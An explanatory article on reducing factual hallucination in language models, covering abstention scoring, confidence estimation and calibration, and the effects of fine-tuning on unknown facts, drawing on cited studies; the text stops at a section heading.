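# Reducing factual hallucination in language models by training them to abstain and grounding them in recorded knowledge

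## Wrong answers, abstentions and how both are counted

Large language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. People often ask chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, factual questions such as who directed a film, when a treaty took effect, or which country a company operates in. When a model has not learned the answer, it usually produces one anyway, in the same confident tone as the rest of its output. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers have two main ways to reduce it. They can train the model to abstain when it is unsure, which also suppresses some answers that would have been right, or they can have the system look the fact up in a database or on the web. The value of these remedies depends on how many correct answers users lose for each wrong answer avoided, and on how many of those lost answers lookup recovers.

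In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### What counts as a factual hallucination

A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model presents as fact. It is easy to confuse with unfaithfulness, which is a conflict between the model's output and a document the user supplied. Suppose a company report gives revenue of 40 million and the model's summary gives 14 million. Anyone can spot that error by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the company. Kalai and colleagues use the common labels, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic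 if it contradicts the training data or outside reality. If the report itself has the revenue wrong, a faithful summary repeats the falsehood, and any system that looks facts up can repeat its sources' errors in the same way.

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong, for example by saying "I am unsure about the answer". It differs from a safety refusal, in which a model declines because its developer trained it to withhold the material. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen may well be able to give the right answer.

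### Where an answer can come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The knowledge a model can recall from those weights, without consulting a source, is called parametric knowledge. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model also picks up errors and outdated information from the training text, which ends at a cutoff date. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples or with rewards, mostly to shape how it responds. They train it to abstain during this stage.

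The alternative to recall is retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an external collection for relevant text or records, places what it finds in the model's prompt, and the model answers from that. The collection may be ordinary web pages or it may be a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of entity, attribute and value. One such triple is:

(Maharashtra Metro Rail Corporation Limited, country, India)

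A program can turn this triple into the question "In which country is Maharashtra Metro Rail Corporation Limited located?" and compare the model's reply with the stored value. "India" is correct, "Nepal" is wrong, and "I am unsure" is an abstention. A lookup system can also use the same triple as the record it answers from. Because the triple holds a single attribute of a single entity (an atomic fact), there is little room to argue about the grade, unlike with a paragraph-long biography that makes eleven claims.

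### Three outcomes, four measures

Every question therefore ends in one of three ways, and four measures summarise the counts:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers.
- Risk is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of all questions, abstentions included, that it answers wrongly.
- The factuality score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so an abstention counts as zero.

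Risk and hallucination rate differ only in their denominators, but this matters a great deal. Four invented systems, each given the same 100 questions, illustrate this. The baseline answers nearly every question. Random withholding is the baseline with a random half of its answers suppressed. Selective withholding is the baseline with 15 doubtful answers suppressed, 12 of which were wrong. The sparse model is a separate, much weaker system that rarely answers.

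| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Risk | Hallucination rate | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72 | 18 | 10 | 90% | 20% | 18% | 54 |
| Random withholding | 36 | 9 | 55 | 45% | 20% | 9% | 27 |
| Selective withholding | 69 | 6 | 25 | 75% | 8% | 6% | 63 |
| Sparse model | 6 | 4 | 90 | 10% | 40% | 4% | 2 |

The sparse model has the lowest hallucination rate in the table and also the highest risk. A developer could truthfully advertise that it hallucinates on only 4% of questions, even though 40% of the answers it gives are wrong.

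Withholding half of a model's answers at random halves its hallucination rate without improving its judgement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point against much of the earlier literature in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They observe that any single score over all questions has to count abstentions somehow. Plain accuracy counts them as wrong answers, the hallucination rate counts them as correct ones, and the factuality score puts them midway. Scoring only the answered questions avoids this choice but hides how many questions went unanswered. They recommend reporting coverage and risk together and comparing systems at equal coverage.

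In the same table, selective withholding loses 3 correct answers and avoids 12 wrong ones, or 0.25 correct answers lost per error avoided. Random withholding loses 36 correct answers and avoids 9 wrong ones, or 4 lost per error avoided.

### When abstaining pays

Whether a given exchange rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is the penalty. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

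$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0. So answering is better exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0, the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. With λ = 1, which is the factuality score, the threshold is one half. With λ = 3, it is three quarters. An answer that is 70% likely to be right then scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain, while one that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

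λ is also the exchange rate at which withholding breaks even. Each correct answer given up costs 1 point and each wrong answer avoided saves λ, so a batch of withheld answers raises the score only if it contains fewer than λ correct answers for every wrong one. Random withholding, at four to one, would pay only if an error did more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Selective withholding pays at any λ above 0.25.

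All this requires a usable estimate of p, which is hard to get. Developers can also use the scoring rule as a training reward.

### The argument from grading incentives

At λ = 0 the baseline in the table scores 72 and selective withholding scores 69, even though the baseline gives three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, base their explanation of why hallucination persists on this fact. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in spring 2026. The first half of their argument explains how hallucinations arise in pretraining, and the second explains why later training fails to remove them.

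The pretraining half starts from a generous assumption, that the training text contains no falsehoods at all. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a yes-or-no task, "is this text valid?", in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: call a text valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The authors then prove that

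$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv is the rate at which the classifier misjudges validity. The second term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates and one correct date. The third term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the probability that the training distribution gives to them. It is a weak kind of miscalibration, and it concerns the model's probabilities for text rather than the confidence it states. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

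A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones must also generate errors. Models can learn to recognize correct spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For such arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" ties the error rate to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. By an old statistical estimate of Alan Turing's, that share also indicates how much the training data left out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since those appear many times. The result holds even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know".

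What this work shows about truth depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this work builds, a fact is anything the distribution of documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The later version explicitly separates valid texts from errors, but it links training data to truth by assuming that the data are true. The authors add that errors in real data should only make matters worse.

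The bound holds for any model, but it forces errors only when δ is small, meaning the model is calibrated in this weak sense. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, corrects the popular belief that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that a model can abstain.

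Why, then, do fine-tuned models still guess? The second half of the argument runs as follows.

1. Most benchmarks grade an answer as right or wrong and give an abstention nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 survey, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.
2. Under such grading, some answer always has a nonzero chance of being right, so the best response is never to abstain. This is the case λ = 0, and the proof takes a few lines. It needs a finite set of plausible answers with a correct one among them, and a test-taker that can tell how the grading works.
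3. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models by these scores.
4. Methods that reduce hallucination by abstaining therefore look like a step backwards, and developers have less reason to adopt them.

Searching the web doesn't get around step 2, since guessing still pays whenever the search comes up empty.

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues has some direct evidence for step 4. They gave four leading models from late 2025 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The paper reports accuracy and the factuality score, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

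| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Correct answers lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 0.3 |

The ratios are rough because they come from scores given to two decimals, but all four models improved under any penalty for wrong answers above about a half. Their accuracy fell, so a laboratory that ranks its models by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

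The argument relies on step 3 more than the evidence justifies. The experiment shows which system would win under each scoring rule, but it does not measure how much more a model guesses when trained towards accuracy scores. The proof in step 2 shows what maximises a score, which a real model may not do. Few would dispute that developers care about leaderboards, but how much of present-day hallucination this explains remains open.

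The authors propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the scoring rule in each question, for instance that an error loses 3 points and an abstention loses none. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the value in the later paper.) A model could then guess only when errors carry no penalty. The authors concede that real users rarely state a threshold.

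Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report evidence against this remedy in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, and let them abstain on questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made little difference. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong at that penalty averages −9.1 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

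The models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. They were different models, and they were asked for obscure facts instead of being given problems to work through. Either difference could explain the contrast. Even so, without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they too answered far more often than they should have. Mohamadi and colleagues accept the diagnosis, since they blame training that rewards any answer over none. Their results make it doubtful that a sentence in the prompt can undo such training in an existing model. The results don't show whether developers who had to compete on penalised benchmarks would build models that abstain when they should.

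## How a language model's confidence is measured

Researchers cannot directly observe p, the probability that a model's answer is right, so they estimate it. In what follows, confidence means any number used as this estimate. Five estimators are in common use, and they differ considerably in how much computation and how much access to the model they need.

### Five estimators

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to give, along with its answer, a number between 0 and 1 or one of ten phrases running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This adds a few words of output, or one extra call if the rating is requested separately, and it works with commercial models whose internals are closed. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, whose weights Google has published, has already computed something like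 confidence by the time it finishes answering, rather than making the number up on request. When they copied the model's internal state from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

Another estimator uses the probabilities from which the model generates text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an answer of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, to a question q, the mean log-probability is

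$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Taking the exponential of s gives a number between 0 and 1. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this number is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, but the provider has to expose them.

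Token probabilities are a flawed measure of confidence because they depend on wording as well as on fact. When asked who the first US president was, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", which are the same answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the answer probabilities of three early models matched their accuracy poorly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a good match from larger models by labelling the possible answers with letters, so that each answer was a single token.

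Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem for open questions too. A program sends the model the same question, say, 20 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the model draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The program then groups the answers that mean the same and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 14 of the 20 answers name the same film director, confidence is 0.7. This method requires generating 20 answers per question and grouping them. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard is a version that needs about the least computation possible.

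Semantic entropy starts from the same groups but takes all of them into account. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy, H, is 0 when all the answers agree, and it grows as they become more varied. Suppose 10 of 20 answers give 1912 as the date of a treaty. If the other ten all give 1913, H is 0.69. If they give ten different years, H is 1.84. Agreement is 0.5 in both cases, so only the entropy distinguishes a choice between two candidates from wild guessing. Measuring entropy takes as much computation as repeated sampling, including the comparisons of meaning, for which developers often use a second model.

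The remaining estimator uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer as it processes text. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at one position, and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the model will be right. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation per question, but it requires access to the model's internals and enough graded questions to train on. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. It did well on the kinds of question in its training set. On other kinds it still separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were far from the model's actual accuracy.

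### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can go wrong in two unrelated ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number n_b of answers in the bin:

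$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

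Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and states 98% confidence in each correct answer and 92% in each wrong one. Its calibration is poor, since the answers at 92% are never right, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.38. But every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. All ten answers are above that threshold, so the total score is 6 − 12 = −6. A developer who checks some graded answers and raises the threshold to 95% keeps the six correct answers, drops the four wrong ones and scores +6.

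Conversely, if the model gave each of the ten answers a confidence of 60%, its calibration error would be 0 but its AUROC would be 0.5, because no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A fixed threshold, calculated from the penalty alone, therefore requires calibration, at least for scores near the threshold. A developer can instead tune the threshold by trying values on graded questions. A tuned threshold requires discrimination, and the graded questions must resemble the ones users will ask, because a score that corresponds to 90% accuracy on film trivia may correspond to 40% on company accounts.

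In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they had converted to multiple choice. They also recalibrated each score, using 1,000 other questions to learn how to adjust confidence to match accuracy.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE, before → after | Stated confidence: AUROC | Token probability: ECE, before → after | Token probability: AUROC |
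|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 → 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.257 → 0.037 | 0.746 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 → 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.290 → 0.079 | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 → 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.242 → 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 → 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.388 → 0.033 | 0.631 |

Recalibration removed most of the calibration error, but it could not improve the ranking of answers because it kept their scores in the same order. GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated afterward but still nearly useless for choosing which answers to withhold. The AUROC values in the table are less certain than they appear, because the paper's main text gives a different figure, 0.90, for GPT-4o's token probabilities.

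### Stated confidence in six models

Meta's ConfQA is a method for training a model to abstain, and the paper that presents it begins by asking whether training is necessary. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, asked six models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of three developers: Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet. The questions came from three sets:

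- Head-to-Tail has 1,200 simple questions about single attributes of entities, from the DBpedia knowledge graph and the film database IMDb.
- SimpleQA supplied the same short questions that Kalai and colleagues used.
- CRAG supplied 642 questions whose answers don't change over time, some of which require comparing or combining several facts.

The researchers dropped the abstentions, sorted the remaining answers into equal-sized bins by stated confidence and computed the accuracy of each bin. Higher confidence mostly went with higher accuracy, but the models tended to be overconfident. On CRAG, Llama-3.1-70B's answers with a stated confidence of 80% were right 33% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, a developer who trusted the 80% figure would expect to gain 0.2 points per answer but would lose about 1.7.

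Within each family, the smaller model was often more confident, except for Claude 3.5 on CRAG. The models were most overconfident on SimpleQA. Huang and colleagues read 50 of its questions and found that they were often about an obscure detail of something fairly well known, such as the month and year in which Service Pack 3 for Windows Fundamentals for Legacy PCs came out. They suspect this combination inflates confidence.

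Popularity had no consistent effect on calibration. The researchers ranked entities by traffic and divided them into head, torso and tail, each accounting for a third of the traffic, so the head contains a few famous entities and the tail many obscure ones. Confidence was better calibrated for head entities than for the rest on Head-to-Tail, but on CRAG it was better calibrated for tail entities. Huang and colleagues infer that how complex the question is matters as well as how famous its subject is. The three CRAG groups have only 90 to 99 questions each, so some of the reversal may be noise. Either way, a developer can't correct for overconfidence just by checking how famous the subject is.

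Agreement among 20 sampled answers was mostly better calibrated than stated confidence, and on CRAG it was close to perfectly calibrated. But the method requires generating 20 answers to each question to decide whether to show one, which is a lot of computation for a system that answers millions of questions a day.

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that stated confidence is too inflated to determine when a system should look a fact up, and that fine-tuning is therefore necessary. That doesn't quite follow, because inflation is a calibration fault that a developer can often correct for by tuning the threshold on graded answers. A better argument from the same data is that the inflation varies between question sets, so a threshold tuned on one set may work poorly on the next. The AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 in the table above are a stronger reason to distrust stated confidence, at least on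 hard multiple-choice questions.

### What token probabilities miss

In that table, token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but this isn't a general rule. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 open trivia questions, of which it answered 75.5% correctly. The two measures performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 for token probabilities and 0.74 for stated confidence.

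The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. Among the wrong answers, token probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the activations just after the answer was much better than either (0.96).

The researchers' explanation is that token probability reflects how strongly the model favoured an answer while producing it, whereas checking a finished answer is a different computation. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The probe's high score is for predicting whether the model will reject its own answer, which can differ from whether the answer is wrong. In the multiple-choice study, Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict correctness from activations just before the answer,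 and it reached only 0.59.

On this second look, Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A system that withheld every answer the model rejected would lose about 1.5 correct answers per 100 questions and avoid about 7.8 wrong ones, or roughly 0.2 correct answers lost per error avoided. It would still give about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Do models use confidence when they abstain?

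An outsider may be able to extract a confidence signal that plays no part in what the model does. A model could abstain because of a question's topic or phrasing, for instance. Kumaran and colleagues designed their multiple-choice study to test this, in four phases:

1. The model picks one of four options and can't abstain. The researchers record the recalibrated probability of its choice and, separately, its stated confidence.
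2. The same questions return with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct answer, although all of them do.
3. The researchers alter the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence, and observe whether it abstains more or less.
4. The prompt states a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and tells the model to abstain if its confidence is lower.

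In phase 2, confidence from phase 1 was the main predictor of abstention. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any single feature of the question's content. Stated confidence independently improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even though it was the less accurate predictor of correctness.

The researchers fitted a curve giving the probability that the model abstains at each level of confidence. The inferred threshold is the confidence level at which the model abstains half the time. The table also shows the penalty λ for which this threshold would be the right one. The last column, from phase 4, gives the stated threshold at which the model abstains half the time when its confidence is 80%. This would be 80% for a model that followed the instruction exactly.

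| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Inferred threshold | Matching λ | Stated threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 3.3 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 2.9 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.6 | 54% |

The models in phase 2 were told only that it was better to be safe than sorry, not how large the penalty for an error would be. They behaved as if the penalty differed greatly from one model to another. The figure for GPT-4o is uncertain. The paper's coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone put GPT-4o's threshold near 56%.

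For the intervention in phase 3, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a wide margin between its best option and the option to abstain, and 25 that it had answered correctly with a narrow margin. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then shifted the model's activations along this direction, towards high or low confidence, while it processed 500 new questions. The abstention rate fell from about 28% to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence, and rose to 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence. Using a statistical decomposition, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

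So something along that direction causes abstention. It is harder to tell whether that something is confidence, because the researchers selected the two groups partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining. A direction that meant only "choose option 5" would produce some of the same results. But the groups also differed widely in the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, and the results from phases 2 and 4 also support a role for confidence. Confidence therefore seems to influence abstention in these models, though it is less certain how much of the steering effect it explains.

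Instructions appeared more effective in Phase 4 than in the study by Mohamadi and colleagues, where models barely reacted to a stated penalty. In Phase 4, models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. But with the first prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the results may not apply to models that do.

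A model can act on its confidence quite consistently and still gain little if that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. When GPT-4o was given the option to abstain, its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. It gave up about 1.5 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with about 1.75 if it had withheld answers at random. For DeepSeek, the corresponding figures are 1.9 and 2.1.

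### Confident errors and the knowledge boundary

All of these estimators have trouble detecting errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose most of the training text names the wrong inventor for some device. The model will probably state high confidence in that name and give it a high token probability. It will also repeat the name in nearly every sample, so the semantic entropy will be close to 0. A probe can help only if the model's internal activations differ between such errors and correct answers.

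It is hard to say how common such errors are. The closest evidence comes from the trivia study, in which Gemma confirmed 68% of its own wrong answers. That figure overstates the problem, partly because the model was strongly biased towards answering "yes". When Kumaran and colleagues asked it to answer again, it changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just confirmed. About half of all its wrong answers still survived both checks.

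These cases make it unclear what it means to say that a model doesn't know something. Researchers speak of a knowledge boundary between the questions that a model can answer from its weights and those that it can't. Where the boundary runs depends on the test for knowing. Take four invented questions, each with 20 sampled answers:

| Question | Sampled answers | Share correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
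| A | 20 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 correct, 11 different wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 20 different wrong ones | 0 | 0.05 |
| D | the same wrong one 19 times, another once | 0 | 0.95 |

Kadavath and colleagues took the share of sampled answers that were correct as the true value of P(IK). By that test, A lies inside the boundary, C and D lie outside it, and B shows that the boundary is gradual. The boundary also shifts with the prompt, since their classifier's estimates rose when a relevant source document accompanied the question. If the test is instead whether the sampled answers agree, D falls inside the boundary with A, because the model answers D confidently but incorrectly.

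Huang and colleagues label a question "I am unsure about the answer" whenever the model gets it wrong, so their method trains the model to express doubt about D as well as C. If nothing inside the model marks D as doubtful, the model can learn to abstain on D only by memorising the question or by picking up features that tend to go with error, such as an obscure subject. A method that trains on agreement alone, without reference answers, has no signal that would suppress D, and the next section includes a count of such errors. Only an outside record can correct D, but a system that consults the record only when the model is unsure will not consult it for D.

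## Fine-tuning a model to say it is unsure

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each question with a target, the text the model should learn to produce, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that target more probable. Choosing the target is easy when the model already answers correctly, but harder when it answers wrongly. For example, when researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?", its most probable answers included "film director" and "actor". The target could be the true answer, "journalist", the model's own answer, "film director", or an admission such as "I am unsure".

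### The true answer

Using "journalist" as the target answer should teach the model one more fact. But if nothing in its weights already supports that answer, training also rewards the model for stating something specific without grounds, which may become a habit.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S. They took questions about 12 kinds of fact from the knowledge graph Wikidata and first measured what the model knew. For each question they used ten different prompts, and from each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

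- Highly known: the most probable answer is right with every prompt (24% of questions).
- Maybe known: it is right with some prompts (23%).
- Weakly known: it is never right, but at least one sampled answer is (17%). Scott McGrew's occupation belongs here.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right (36%).

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, always using the true answer as the target. They tested each fine-tuned model on questions whose answers were not in its training set. The models always answered, so any drop in correct answers meant an equal rise in wrong ones.

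The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the point of best performance on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With a training set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points. Across all the training sets, a linear formula fitted the results well:

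$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here N is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. For the half-unknown set, the formula gives a drop of about 4 points from learning the unknown half, which matches the observed drop. On seven kinds of fact absent from training, the harm was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0.

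One model was trained only on unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, its accuracy on unknown test questions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%, while its accuracy on highly known ones, which it had answered correctly every time before this training, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked accuracy on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

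They also found two ways to prevent most of the damage. One is to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, and to freeze the rest. The model then learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. The other is self-distillation. The researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with an extra penalty for drifting away from the copy. Leaving out a temperature adjustment, the quantity that training minimises is

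$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's, and μ sets its weight. With this penalty the model learned nearly as many new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only 2 points. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

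The two papers disagree about the cause, even though Gekhman is an author of both. The 2024 paper favours the explanation that the model learns a habit of producing answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts overwrite old ones that resemble them. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. When the researchers made names of intermediate similarity, 10,000 new facts lowered accuracy by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, with larger drops for names whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of real cities.

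They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject (its key) to an answer. Learning a new fact with answer a changes the score of any answer y to an old question by roughly

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \rho$$

where η is the size of the training step, the u's are the directions in the model's output space that stand for answers (ū is their average under the model's current prediction), and ρ is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece, since the two keys are similar. A random code has a key with less overlap, so it pushes much less.

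This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A model might learn to guess about city-like names and treat codes as a separate kind of question, and then the guessing would also spread by similarity. More importantly for abstention, Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on facts the model had known, so their experiment shows why a model forgets but not whether it becomes more willing to answer questions whose answers it never knew.

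In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on general conversations. They broke each training answer into separate claims. To decide whether the model knew a claim, they had another model write five questions about it and sampled two answers to each from Qwen. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew one that contradicted it. They then made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known. After training, they asked the models for biographies of 500 people.

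| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first refused over fifty times as often as the last. This is likely because recall separates the questions to answer from the ones to refuse only when the model can recall everything in the training answers. Forgetting alone would not obviously produce this difference, so the habit explanation is probably at least partly right. However, the experiment covers a single model and dataset, and the three training sets also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer.

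### The model's own answer

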